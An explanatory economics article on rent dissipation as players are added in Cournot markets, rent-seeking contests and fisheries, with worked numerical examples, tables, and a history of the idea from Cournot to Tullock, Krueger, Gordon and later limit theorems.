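# Rent dissipation in competitive games as the number of players grows

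## What is rent dissipation, and in which games does it occur?

Rent dissipation occurs when firms, lobbyists, fishing crews or others competing for the same source of profit use up or give away part or all of that profit by competing. The loss usually grows with the number of competitors, and the whole profit can disappear when there are very many of them.

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to draw a resource into its use. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* defines it as what producers get minus the least they would accept. A trader who would work for $40,000 a year but earns $100,000 because the government issues few import licences receives a rent of $60,000.

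Each player i chooses an action x_i, which may be an output, a sum of money or a number of boats. The aggregate action X is the sum of all players' actions, so if two sellers each bring 4 cases of water to market, X is 8. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action. Everyone driving on the left is an example. In a symmetric equilibrium, identical players also choose the same action, as when two sellers with equal costs each bring 4 cases because that is the best reply to the other's 4. An equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group, and in the games below it usually is not.

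### Three games

The oldest of them comes from the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot (1838), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two proprietors who own identical springs and supply the same market. Each decides how much water to sell, and the price depends on the total. With a price p(X) and a cost c per unit, a seller's payoff is

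x_i × (p(X) − c).

Suppose the price in dollars is 14 − X, where X is the total number of cases sold, and each case costs $2 to supply. A single owner of both springs would sell 6 cases at $8 and earn $36. When the price is a − X and each case costs c, each of n sellers produces (a − c)/(n + 1) cases in equilibrium (Serrano, 2023, *Comment on Nomidis "Revisiting Cournot and Neoclassical Economics"*). Two sellers therefore bring 4 cases each, the price falls to $6, and each earns $16.

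The two proprietors could have earned $18 each by selling only 3 cases each. Cournot explained why they don't, and the theory still relies on his explanation. If one proprietor sells 3 cases, the other does better by selling 4.5, which brings in $20.25. The first then adjusts, and their successive reactions move both away from the output that was best for them jointly. Cournot thought only a formal agreement could keep them at 3 cases each.

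The second game is a contest. Players spend money to win a prize worth V, such as a monopoly licence, and the losers do not get their money back. If p_i is player i's chance of winning, the payoff is

V × p_i − x_i.

In the simplest version of a contest, a player's chance of winning equals their share of all spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties, where a party that pays for 60 per cent of the advertisements has a 60 per cent probability of taking office. A player who spends x_i then has an expected payoff of x_i × (V/X − 1), where V is the value of the prize and X is the total spending of all players.

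In the third game the players share a pasture or a fishery. Each extra boat leaves fewer fish for the others, so the average value of the catch per boat, A(X), falls as the fleet grows. A crew that sends out x_i boats at a cost of c each receives

x_i × (A(X) − c).

All three payoffs have the same form, a player's own action multiplied by a margin m(X) that depends on everybody's actions together.

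| Game | Action x_i | Margin m(X) | Where the lost rent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot market | Output | p(X) − c | To buyers, through a lower price |
| Contest, simplest rule | Spending | V/X − 1 | Burnt, or paid to whoever receives the spending |
| Shared fishery or pasture | Boats or animals | A(X) − c | Burnt in surplus boats and lost catch |

The margin shrinks as X grows. A player who adds a unit lowers the return on every unit in the game but bears only the loss on their own units. Rivals bear the rest, and the share of the loss that each player ignores grows with the number of rivals.

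### Shrinking shares, vanishing totals and waste

"Competition drives profit to zero" can mean that each player's payoff tends to zero, that the players' total profit tends to zero, or that society has wasted the lost rent. Writers often confuse these three claims, which need quite different support.

If total profit can never exceed some bound B, however many players there are, then each of n players in a symmetric equilibrium gets at most B/n, which tends to zero as n grows. In the market for spring water, B is $36, the profit of a single owner; in a contest, it is the prize. Payoffs shrink even without rivalry, since a hundred proprietors who formed a perfect cartel and split the $36 equally would get 36 cents each, although no rent would be lost. The argument needs the bound, so it fails where demand grows along with the number of sellers. If the players differ, it applies only to the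 average payoff, since one strong player may still earn a good deal while the rest earn almost nothing.

Vanishing total profit is a much stronger result, though half of it is easy to show. Cornes and Hartley (2002) point out in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that a contestant can always spend nothing and receive nothing, so no equilibrium payoff is negative, and total spending cannot exceed the prize when players do not randomize. Total profit in equilibrium is therefore at least zero. Showing that it falls to zero requires working out how large the aggregate action becomes, which depends on the rules of the game.

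How much of the prize players dissipate depends on the rules of the contest. In *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987), the player with the largest outlay wins outright. A rival could beat any predictable outlay by spending slightly more, so the players choose their outlays at random, and on average they spend the entire prize between them. This happens with any number of players from two up, provided that they are risk-neutral and face no minimum outlay. By contrast, Cornes and Hartley's results include a contest in which the chances of winning are proportional to the square root of what each player spends. If the contestants are identical, together they keep at least half the prize however many take part, so their total profit does not fall to zero as their number grows, even though each one's payoff does.

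Whether the lost rent is wasted is a separate question, because it may go to someone other than the players. The water market and the fishery are useful to compare because they can have exactly the same payoffs. In the water market, with very many sellers, total output approaches 12 cases, the price approaches the cost of $2, and the sellers lose the $36 of profit that a single owner would have made. That $36 goes to buyers, who pay $6 less on each of the 6 cases they would have bought anyway. Buyers also gain $18 on cases that the higher price had kept them from buying, for a total gain of $54.

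Now suppose a fishing boat costs $2,000 a season, and each boat lands fish worth 14 − X thousand dollars when X boats are at sea, with the fish price set in a large outside market. The margin per boat, in thousands of dollars, is the same 12 − X. Six boats would yield a rent of $36,000. With very many independent crews, the fleet approaches twelve boats and the rent approaches zero, as before. But the value of the total catch falls from $48,000 to $24,000 while the cost of the fleet doubles from $12,000 to $24,000, and nobody receives the lost $36,000. The two games are identical to the players, so an observer who saw only their profits could not tell the beneficial game from the harmful one.

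Contests lie between these extremes, and where each one falls depends on what the spending buys. Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), described governments that hand out import licences in proportion to firms' capacity. A firm may then build a plant that it will leave partly idle, just to get more licences. Spending on that idle capacity is nearly pure waste. Airlines under regulated fares are a less clear-cut case. Posner, in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), argued that when a regulator holds fares above cost, airlines compete by improving service until their costs rise to meet the fare. Passengers benefit from the better service, but by less than it costs, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the regulation.

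Krueger and Posner both thought bribery wastes resources, even though the bribe itself only moves money from the briber to the official. If an official post brings in bribes, people will spend resources competing for it, and Krueger noted that they may do so by getting extra education or staying unemployed while they wait for an appointment. An honest auction is a better way than bribery to turn waste into a transfer. Posner compared auctions with the hearings at which American broadcasters argued for television licences. Applicants spent their money on arguing their case, whereas in an auction that money would go to the public.

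Owners and regulators can also prevent rent dissipation by limiting each user's access. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* describes how some English villages protected their common pastures by "stinting", which limited the number of animals each herdsman could graze. A limit on the total alone is much less effective. When governments cap the whole catch, or the number of fishing days, but let crews compete for shares of it, the crews overinvest in boats and equipment. The fish may survive, but the overinvestment still dissipates the rent.

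### How the idea developed

Cournot had already worked out most of the market case. He showed that when springs cost nothing to run, the price keeps falling towards zero as the number of proprietors rises. A separate chapter covers "unlimited competition", in which each producer is so small that removing its whole output would not noticeably change the price. The price then equals marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Producers still earn income in that chapter because marginal cost rises with output, so each one makes a profit on its earlier, cheaper units. Cournot called this income rent. By contrast, total profit disappears in the spring-water example partly because every case costs the same $2.

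Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) trace the argument that shared resources are overused to lectures Lloyd gave in the 1830s, and say its modern version is usually credited to the economists Gordon and Scott, writing in the 1950s. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, held that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, a history of the model, Gordon found that crews would earn the most rent by fishing less than the amount that maximises the catch, but that they compete this rent away because nobody owns the fish. The argument later led fishery managers to adopt individual tradable quotas.

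The economic study of contests grew out of work on the cost of monopoly. In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1 per cent of national product. He counted only the purchases that high prices prevented, and treated the monopolist's profit as a harmless transfer from customers. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Gordon Tullock objected that firms would spend resources to obtain such a profit. He later gave the example, in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), of a firm that pays $99 to secure a monopoly worth $100. Its accounts show a profit of $1, so a statistician who works from them will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters. Krueger, who did not cite Tullock's article, published much the same theory in 1974 and introduced the term "rent seeking".

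Krueger and Posner equated the waste with the whole rent. In Posner's example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000 to win it. The winner makes $900,000, but the firms' combined profit is zero. Posner assumed this outcome by treating the pursuit of monopoly as a competitive business with an expected profit of zero. Krueger's well-known figures rest on a similar assumption. Krueger estimated rents at 7.3 per cent of national income in India in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures show how much there was to compete for. They measure waste only if one believes, as Krueger said, that people did compete for the rents. David Henderson, an encyclopedia editor, notes that Krueger never estimated what share of the rents was dissipated.

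Tullock came to doubt that competitors spend the full value of a rent to win it. Cornes and Hartley report the objection that full dissipation can "explain too much", since Tullock offered examples in which spending seemed to fall well short of the rent at stake. If lobbyists spent the full value of every favour that governments hand out, lobbying ought to be an enormous industry, but it appears to be a small one. Posner suggested a possible answer: most of the spending goes into failed attempts that nobody records, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns or bids for bank charters. That may account for some of the gap, but it is an awkward defence because unrecorded spending looks much the same as no spending. Tullock tried other explanations, which Charles Rowley lists in the introduction to Tullock (2005), *The Rent-Seeking Society*. They are that politicians have to disguise favours in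 inefficient forms that leave little for the recipient, that lobbying may become less effective as its scale grows, and that some people dislike lobbying.

In 1980 Tullock had also modeled the contest as a lottery in which rivals buy as many tickets as they like and one ticket wins. In this model, dissipation can be calculated from the number of players and how their spending affects their chances of winning, and it can be less than the full prize.

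## Why does profit vanish as players are added?

In the water market, the simplest contest and the fishery, a player's payoff is x_i × m(X), so one calculation shows what happens to total profit in all three. It assumes that the margin m(X) falls as the aggregate action X grows and reaches zero at some finite level Z. In the water market, Z is 12 cases, the output at which the price falls to the cost of $2. The calculation also assumes that demand, or the prize, stays the same as players join.

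Suppose a player adds a small unit of action. The player earns the margin m(X) on that unit, but the unit also lowers the margin on the x_i units they already had. The slope m′(X), a negative number, measures how fast the margin falls. In equilibrium the gain and the loss cancel out:

m(X) + x_i × m′(X) = 0.

In a symmetric equilibrium each player's action is X/n, so

m(X) = −(X/n) × m′(X).

Multiplying both sides by X gives the players' total profit:

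X × m(X) = −X² × m′(X)/n.

Each player gets one nth of that, or −X² × m′(X)/n².

For total profit to vanish, the numerator of this fraction must not grow along with n. The aggregate cannot exceed Z, because beyond Z everyone loses money and would do better to stop. If the margin also never falls by more than some amount M per unit, total profit is at most Z² × M/n. Doubling the number of players halves this upper limit and cuts the limit on each player's profit to a quarter.

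A single owner of all n operations would count the fall in return on every unit, and would choose X so that m(X) + X × m′(X) = 0. An independent player counts only the fall on their own units, which are 1/n of the total, so with a hundred players each one ignores 99 per cent of the loss they cause.

The calculation describes an equilibrium without proving that one exists. In *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, Kotchen and Salant (2009) prove existence for shared resources when each player's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as they increase their own action. They also show that the aggregate rises with every player added and approaches the level at which the margin is zero.

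### A market with up to a hundred sellers

Suppose the margin in dollars is 100 − X, so each extra unit lowers the price by $1. Each of n sellers then produces 100/(n + 1) units. The last column of the table gives each seller's profit if total output stayed at 50 units, the amount a single seller would choose.

| Sellers | Total output | Margin | Total profit | Profit per seller | Profit per seller with output held at 50 |
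|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | $50.00 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | $33.33 | $2,222 | $1,111 | $1,250 |
| 5 | 83.3 | $16.67 | $1,389 | $278 | $500 |
| 10 | 90.9 | $9.09 | $826 | $83 | $250 |
| 100 | 99.0 | $0.99 | $98 | $0.98 | $25 |

Adding a second seller reduces the group's total profit by only 11 per cent. With ten sellers, total profit is two thirds lower than with one, and with a hundred it is 96 per cent lower.

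Ten sellers cannot stay at a total of 50 units, for the same reason that Cournot's two proprietors could not stay at 3 cases each. If they start with 5 units each and one of them adds a unit, that seller earns 6 × $49 = $294 instead of $250, a gain of $44, while the other nine together lose $45. Sellers still have a reason to expand until total output reaches 90.9 units.

In the simplest contest, the margin is V/X − 1 and its slope is −V/X². The X² in the formula cancels, which leaves a total profit of V/n and a payoff of V/n² for each contestant. Under this rule, the ten firms in Posner's example would each spend $90,000 competing for the $1 million monopoly and make a total profit of $100,000 rather than none. The slope is very steep when X is close to zero, but this doesn't affect the result because two or more contestants together always spend at least half the prize. The calculation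 doesn't cover the contest with square roots, in which identical players keep at least half the prize, because a player's payoff there is not their own spending times a common margin.

A margin that falls very steeply as output rises can protect profit even when there are many sellers. Suppose the margin stays at $50 until total output reaches 50 units, then drops steadily to zero by 50.1 units. A seller who pushes output past 50 loses much of its own profit, so up to 500 sellers can share the full $2,500. Beyond that number, each seller's output is so small that it gains more from extra sales than it loses from the lower margin. With 5,000 sellers, total profit is about $250. If the margin fell straight to zero at 50 units, any number of sellers could keep the whole $2,500.

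### What a fixed aggregate implies

When total investment is fixed, its level determines whether profit goes to zero as investors are added.

Suppose a government quota or a cartel holds output at 50 units however many sellers there are. The margin stays at $50 and total profit at $2,500, split among more sellers. A looser quota of 90 units would leave a total profit of $900. Total profit disappears only if total output settles at 100 units, where the margin is zero. Someone who knows only that total investment is constant can therefore conclude that the average investor's payoff shrinks, but not that investors as a group earn nothing.

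Keeping total output down also gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Under the 50-unit quota, each of a hundred sellers supplies half a unit and earns $25. A seller who secretly added one unit would earn 1.5 × $49 = $73.50, nearly three times as much.

The contest formula also shows how much rent crews lose when a regulator caps the total catch but lets them compete for shares of it. If they divide a catch worth R in proportion to their effort, a crew's payoff is R × x_i/X − c × x_i. This is the simplest contest again, with the catch as the prize, and the crews together keep R/n. Ten crews would spend nine tenths of the catch's value on effort, even though the regulator had successfully protected the catch. Knapp and Murphy (2010), in *Voluntary Approaches to Transitioning from Competitive Fisheries to Rights-Based Management*, designed a laboratory experiment around fisheries of this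 kind, in which a limited group of fishermen compete for shares of a set total.

### The commons

In a fishery without a cap, each of the X boats has a margin of A(X) − c, where A(X) = F(X)/X is the average catch per boat, F(X) is the total catch, and c is the cost of a boat. A single owner would add boats until the marginal product F′(X), the increase in the total catch from one more boat, fell to c. Someone deciding whether to join an open fishery compares A(X) with c instead, because their boat will bring home an average catch even if most of those fish would otherwise have been caught by other boats.

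Gordon built the 1954 theory on this difference, and the economist Anthony Scott extended it a year later. Scott wrote that under open access, fishing continues until "the average product of effort just covers the marginal cost of effort" (quoted in Karpoff, 2021, *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*). At that point, landing the catch costs as much as the catch is worth. Gordon thought this explained why fishermen were poor even though they worked one of the richest resources on earth.

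Gordon and Scott compared a single owner with unlimited entry. The general condition also covers every number of users in between. With A(X) − c as the margin, it becomes

(1 − 1/n) × A(X) + (1/n) × F′(X) = c.

A single owner considers only the marginal product. With two crews, each gives it half the weight, and with a hundred, each gives it 1 per cent. As crews join, their decisions therefore depend less on marginal product and more on average product.

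Kotchen and Salant cite Steven Cheung's 1970 work and a 1979 book by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal as earlier treatments of the commons as a game between a fixed number of users. In Dasgupta and Heal's model, herdsmen share a village pasture. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016) recount the result in *Harvesting the Commons*. As the group grows, each herd becomes vanishingly small and does little damage, but the total number of cattle rises until their combined damage reduces the rent to zero. If there is a small cost of entry, the number of herdsmen who enter grows without limit as that cost shrinks towards zero, and the rent again disappears.

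Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau distinguish common property from open access, terms that writers often use interchangeably, in a chapter available from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. A group that holds common property can keep outsiders out, whereas anyone may come in under open access. Most real arrangements fall between purely private and purely common property, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. In Baland and Platteau's example, the catch per boat falls in a straight line as the fleet grows. Open access leads to twice the most profitable number of boats, but two fishermen who share the water run only four thirds of the most profitable number. With N fishermen the ratio is 2N/(N + 1), the same as in the table above, where two sellers produce 66.7 units instead of 50. A village that can keep its group small may therefore lose little,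 even if its members never cooperate.

The damage can be much greater when the fish stock responds to fishing. In a numerical example from Kotchen and Salant, the efficient amount of effort is about 0.48 units and open access leads to about 7.5, more than fifteen times as much. The extra effort depletes the stock so much that the sustainable catch falls from about 4.9 to 3.8.

Kotchen and Salant used the example to prove that a tax on fishing can leave every crew better off even if the government keeps all the revenue. The cost of effort affects total profit, −X² × A′(X)/n, only through its influence on X. If −X² × A′(X) rises when X falls, a tax that discourages fishing will raise total profit, because the recovery of the catch is worth more to the crews than the tax they pay. In their example this happens with as few as three crews. But −X² × A′(X) only varies between about 5.25 and 5.33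 over the relevant range, so no tax could raise the crews' profits by more than about 1.5 per cent. The result is therefore more useful for showing how little crews have left to lose than as a way to restore their income.

### When more users do no harm

In the models so far, every extra boat immediately reduces the catch of the others. A resource that regrows may have room for more users, and Dasgupta and colleagues modelled that case. They also objected to the usual method of letting the number of users go to infinity while the resource stays the same size, because the amount available per person then goes to zero. They call this "bad demography". Their model instead uses a population of people who are each too small to affect the stock, and they vary the population's total size, N.

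Each person harvests for their own use until one more unit is worth no more than the cost of collecting it. Call this amount h. Nobody has a reason to take less, since one person's restraint would make no visible difference to the stock. Meanwhile a stock of size S grows by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

a year, where K is the largest stock the ecosystem can support and r is the growth rate when the stock is small. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of K, and it then equals rK/4. This is the largest harvest that can continue indefinitely.

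If N × h is no more than rK/4, a stock that starts at K declines until its growth replaces the harvest, then stays at that level. Everyone gets the amount they want, so a manager could not improve on the result. If N × h is larger, the stock runs out in finite time, even though everyone would have been better off preserving it.

Suppose a forest can grow by at most 1,000 tonnes of wood a year and each household wants 2 tonnes. If 400 households use the forest, they lose nothing when another 100 arrive. With 501 households, the forest eventually disappears, although it shrinks very slowly near half its full size, where the harvest exceeds growth by only about 2 tonnes a year. Up to 500 households, the return to each household does not fall as others join, so the condition that the general result depends on is missing.

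Better tools lower the threshold by making harvesting cheaper, which raises h. A drought that slows the resource's growth also lowers it, so a population that had been harmless for generations may suddenly be too large for the resource to support. A stock that has already fallen very low can collapse even when N is below the threshold. The threshold is sharp partly because of an assumption that harvesting costs the same however scarce the resource becomes. In Gordon's fishery, crews stop when fish become too expensive to find, so the rent tends to disappear before the fish do.

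The model also bears on a dispute about what causes the tragedy of the commons. Garrett Hardin, the ecologist who made the phrase famous in 1968, blamed population growth in a world with limited resources. Karpoff argues that the cause is instead the lack of exclusive rights to the resource. He considers population pressure neither necessary nor sufficient, because two fishermen competing for the best spot are enough to waste part of the rent. His argument is correct when the second fisherman gets in the way of the first, but not in the model of Dasgupta and colleagues, where property rights make no difference until the population passes the threshold. After that, they determine whether the resource survives.

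### How much rent fisheries lose

The World Bank's *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017) estimated that the world's marine fisheries earned about $3 billion in 2012 and could have earned $86 billion. If so, they dissipated more than 96 per cent of the available rent. About 52 per cent of the possible gain would come from cutting spending on surplus fishing effort, the same waste as in the simple fishery with too many boats. Another 33 per cent would come from higher prices as the more valuable species recovered, and 15 per cent from larger catches.

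The estimate depends heavily on a model that treats the whole world as one fishery. An earlier study put the loss for 2004 at about $50 billion. According to the World Bank press release *Giving Oceans a Break Could Generate US$83 Billion in Additional Benefits* (2017), the new study revised that to $88 billion after improving the model and the data and converting to 2012 dollars. A revision that large suggests the exact figure deserves little weight. The lost rent would also take time to recover. If fishing effort fell by 5 per cent a year for ten years, stocks would need about 30 years to reach their best level.

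Older figures on fleet size support a similar conclusion and don't rely on a world model. Baland and Platteau's FAO chapter repeats estimates published in 1994 that Iceland and the European Economic Community could cut their fleets by 40 per cent, and Norway by two thirds, and still catch as much fish.

BOBP-IGO's *Subsidies Reduce Marine Fisheries Wealth Says New World Bank Report* points out that fishing rents are below zero in many countries. Rents can be negative even though players can always stop and earn nothing, because the measure of rent subtracts subsidies. If a government pays s towards the cost c of each boat, crews keep joining until the average catch is worth c − s. The crews then break even, while the fishery as a whole loses s on every boat.

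Open access may not destroy all the rent. *Within-Season Rents*, a paper about fisheries in which fish become costlier to catch as the stock falls, concludes that in many cases crews are more likely to maximise the rent earned within a season than to dissipate it. This could happen if crews stop when the next fish would cost as much to catch as it sells for, since they would still have made money on fish caught earlier in the season, when fish were plentiful. However, crews might spend that money racing to fish early, and maximising one season's rent may reduce the next season's.

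### Sharing the catch

An owner, a tax or individual quotas can keep effort down. Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008) proposed another remedy in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, in which the N users form g teams. Each member pays for their own effort but splits the team's revenue equally with the other members. Sharing revenue encourages members to slack, which is normally a problem for a team but here offsets their incentive to fish too much.

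In equilibrium, total effort satisfies

g × A(X) + X × A′(X) = c × N.

Only the number of teams matters for total effort, whatever their sizes. More teams means more effort, and the best number is

g = 1 + c × (N − 1)/A(X*),

where X* is the most profitable total.

Heintzelman and colleagues illustrate this with twelve producers who have a cost of 3 per unit and face a price of 19 − X. Working separately, they would produce a total of about 14.8 units and earn a total profit of about 18. The formula gives four teams of three, which produce 8 units at a price of 11 and earn 64, the same as a monopolist. Fewer teams would not earn more. If all twelve joined one team, nobody would produce anything, because a member would pay the full cost of 3 for each unit but keep only a twelfth of the revenue, at most about 1.6.

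It is hard to stop people from leaving, because a member who sets up alone keeps all the revenue from their own work and still benefits from the restraint of those who stay. In the example, the four teams stay together only if a person working alone gets at most 39 per cent as much done per hour as a team member. The arrangement therefore suits work that is hard to do alone, such as whaling, or groups whose contracts forbid former members to compete.

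Some fishermen already work this way. A 1988 census counted 147 fishing groups in Japan that pooled their income. Skippers in the glass-shrimp fishery there told researchers they did so mainly to avoid crowding at the best fishing spots, and none mentioned steadier incomes. Heintzelman and colleagues warn that law firms or medical practices could use revenue-sharing partnerships to hold prices near the monopoly level without an agreement between firms. Sharing in a fishery saves effort that would have been wasted, but in an ordinary market most of the extra profit comes from customers.

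Laboratory groups behave much as the theory of team sharing predicts. In *Output Sharing Among Groups Exploiting Common Pool Resources* (Schott, Buckley and colleagues, 2004), twelve participants exploited a shared resource, either alone or in groups of four or six that shared their output. Total effort was close to the equilibrium prediction, and the group size that was best in theory produced the efficient result. In *Size Matters (in Output-Sharing Groups)* (Cherry, Salant and Uler, 2010), laboratory participants voted on the number of groups and chose the optimal number in most cases.

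Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues found that output sharing achieved full efficiency when participants could not communicate. It lost much of its benefit when members of a sharing group could talk to each other, because they slacked less and competed harder against the other groups. They still did better than participants who had no output sharing but could all talk to one another.

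## What happens if the market grows along with the number of sellers?

The spring-water market has room for only 12 cases, however many sellers there are, but many real markets expand as sellers enter. A seller who opens in a new town brings new customers into the market, so total profit may grow even while each seller's profit falls.

Serrano compares three demand curves for n identical sellers with a constant unit cost c. The market is fixed, as before, when p = a − X. It is replicated when p = a − X/n, so each new seller brings a new town whose residents buy as much at any given price as those of each other town. When p = na − X, each new seller brings buyers who want a fixed quantity, a cases, at any price the market is likely to reach, like a hospital that needs a set amount of water. This third type can be called a captive market.

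In equilibrium, a seller's margin equals their own output times the amount by which one more unit lowers the price. That amount is $1 in the fixed and captive markets and 1/n dollars in the replicated market. Each seller in the replicated market therefore produces n(a − c)/(n + 1) cases at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1), and total profit is

n² × (a − c)²/(n + 1)²,

which tends to (a − c)². In the captive market, output per seller and the margin both equal (na − c)/(n + 1). The price tends to a + c and each seller's profit to a².

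If a is 14 and c is 2, all three markets start with the same single seller, who earns $36.

| Sellers | Fixed: total profit | Fixed: per seller | Replicated: total profit | Replicated: per seller | Captive: total profit | Captive: per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | $36 | $36 | $36 | $36 | $36 |
| 2 | $32 | $16 | $64 | $32 | $150 | $75 |
| 10 | $11.90 | $1.19 | $119 | $11.90 | $1,574 | $157 |
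| 100 | $1.41 | $0.01 | $141 | $1.41 | $19,159 | $192 |
| Limit | $0 | $0 | $144 | $0 | No limit | $196 |

Total profit vanishes only in the fixed market. In the replicated market, total profit quadruples, but so many sellers share it that each one's profit still tends to zero. In the captive market, each seller's profit rises as others join.

Competition nevertheless costs the sellers the same proportion of their potential profit in all three markets. Together they earn 4n/(n + 1)² of what a cartel would earn, which is about 4 per cent with a hundred sellers. A cartel serving a hundred towns in the replicated market would make $3,600, while independent sellers make $141. The sellers' share of the total gains from trade also falls at the same rate in each market, although the total grows in the replicated market. If the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay,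 the sellers get 2/(n + 2) of the combined gain, or about 2 per cent with a hundred sellers.

Serrano points out that the gap between price and cost equals a seller's output times the price effect of one more unit, so it can close if either factor approaches zero. In the fixed market, it closes because each seller's output becomes tiny. With 10,000 sellers, each would bring about a thousandth of a case, and Serrano finds this explanation of competitive pricing "not convincing". In the replicated market, each seller still brings almost 12 cases, but the market is so large that one more case hardly changes the price. In the captive market, neither factor approaches zero, so the gap remains.

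### Why sellers who cannot influence the price may still profit

A price-taker is a seller who treats the price as given. When marginal cost rises with output, such a seller can still profit on its earlier units, which cost less to make, as in Cournot's chapter on unlimited competition.

Suppose that producing x cases costs k × x²/2, so the next case costs about kx, and that the market is replicated. In equilibrium each seller produces

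x = a/(1 + k + 1/n)

and earns x² × (k/2 + 1/n). As sellers are added, this tends to

k × a²/(2(1 + k)²).

The formulas for linear demand and quadratic cost in *Market Structure, Scale Economies and Industry Performance* (Amir 2002) give the same result. With a = 14 and k = 1, a single seller earns $32.67. With very many sellers, each sells 7 cases at $7 each and spends $24.50 to produce them. This leaves each seller a profit of $24.50, three quarters of what the single seller earns, so the industry's total profit grows in proportion to the number of sellers. If the sellers leased their springs, the owners could charge up to $24.50 for each one.

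In a fixed market, total profit eventually falls as sellers are added, even if each seller's costs rise with output. A hundred sellers with the same costs would make only $2.83 in total, because each would produce so little that it would have hardly any cheaper units to profit from. Total profit may still rise at first, while the saving from spreading production over more springs outweighs the loss from competition. Amir's formulas put the peak at 1 + k sellers, which is ten if k is 9.

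### The limit theorems and their conditions

Cournot's limit theorem is the claim that the price approaches marginal cost when there are very many producers. Cournot suggested, without formal proof, that it holds when marginal cost rises with output and there are no fixed costs, and that it fails when marginal cost falls. Uchiyama's *Cournot's Limit Theorem and the Cost Functions* confirms both points with diagrams. According to Amir, Roy Ruffin showed in the early 1970s that, provided entry lowers the price, the market becomes competitive if average cost never falls as a firm grows, but not if average cost never rises.

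As more firms enter a fixed market, each firm's output shrinks towards zero, so average cost at very small outputs matters. A steel mill that makes one tonne a year has a very high cost per tonne. Uchiyama also shows that when average cost falls over an initial range of output, the number of firms has a maximum, because with one more, none could cover its costs. Price therefore stays above marginal cost.

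Many firms have a U-shaped average cost curve, with cost per unit falling until output reaches the firm's efficient scale and rising after that. For such firms, economists usually obtain the competitive limit by making the market large relative to the efficient scale. *General Equilibrium with Free Entry* (Novshek and Sonnenschein, 1987) starts with a market that three firms of efficient scale can roughly supply. If every consumer acquires an identical twin, the market needs six firms to supply it at the same price, and each firm is half as large relative to the market. Novshek and Sonnenschein define perfect competition as the limit of this process. Firms take full account of their effect on the price at every stage, so price-taking is a result of the theory, not an assumption.

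Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, gives a short proof of how close such a market comes to the competitive outcome. Let p* be the lowest average cost, y* the efficient scale and D(p*) the amount buyers want at price p*. Suppose anyone can open a firm. Total equilibrium output must then lie between D(p*) − y* and D(p*). If output were above D(p*), the price would be below p* and every firm would lose money. If output were below D(p*) − y*, an outsider could open a firm of efficient scale and make a profit, because the price would still be above p* after the new firm's output was added.

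The same inequality limits profit. Suppose each of a hundred towns would buy 12 cases at the minimum average cost of $2, and the efficient scale is 3 cases. Together, buyers want 1,200 cases at $2, so the firms supply at least 1,197. The price is then at most $2.03 and total profit at most $36. With a thousand towns, the price is at most $2.003 and total profit is still at most $36. Each firm's profit therefore vanishes as the market grows, but the inequality alone doesn't show that total profit does.

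Novshek (1983), in *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, proved a much more general theorem, extending a 1980 result for identical firms with U-shaped or falling average costs. The demand curve approaches a fixed shape while the firms shrink, which makes them small relative to the market, as replication does. A market with scale α has about 1/α firms, and in the simplest case a firm's average cost at output y equals the original firm's average cost at y/α. With α = 1/100, there are about a hundred firms, each with an efficient scale one hundredth of the original. The firms may differ, and their average cost curves may have almost any shape. If demand and the mix of technologies both approach their limits smoothly, an equilibrium exists once α is small enough, and every equilibrium output approaches the competitive one.

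The speed of convergence depends on firms' costs. If average cost is U-shaped, the gap between actual and competitive output is at most a constant times α, so this upper bound falls a hundredfold when firms become a hundred times smaller. If firms have a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost, the bound is proportional to the square root of α, so the same change reduces it only tenfold. In that case, average cost keeps falling however much a firm produces, and the number of active firms grows much more slowly.

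Novshek's theorem requires every firm to become small, and a counterexample shows why. The price is 3 − X, where X is total output, and unit cost rises with output for every firm except one, which can supply any amount at $1 a unit. When all the firms become negligible, the competitive price is $2 and output is 1. But if the exceptional firm remains present as the market grows, output approaches 4/3 and the price approaches about $1.67. That firm then supplies half the market, however many rivals it has. *Cournot Equilibrium at the Limit* (Vijay Adithya C and Narayanan, 2025) shows that firms with a cost advantage can also keep their profits in a fixed market with infinitely many sellers whose constant costs differ.

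Osborne's inequality applies to any equilibrium but does not prove that one exists. Novshek (1985), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, shows that one exists if each firm's marginal revenue, the income from selling one more unit, falls when its rivals sell more. Firms that are small relative to the market usually meet this condition because their marginal revenue is close to the price. If the condition fails at an output a firm might choose, some combinations of firms have no equilibrium.

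### When more sellers raise the price

In a fixed market, more sellers can lead to a higher price. Amir reports a result he published with Val Lambson in 2000, in which the effect of adding sellers depends on whether the price or marginal cost falls faster as output rises. Adding sellers lowers the price if the price falls faster, and raises it if marginal cost does. Profit per seller falls in both cases.

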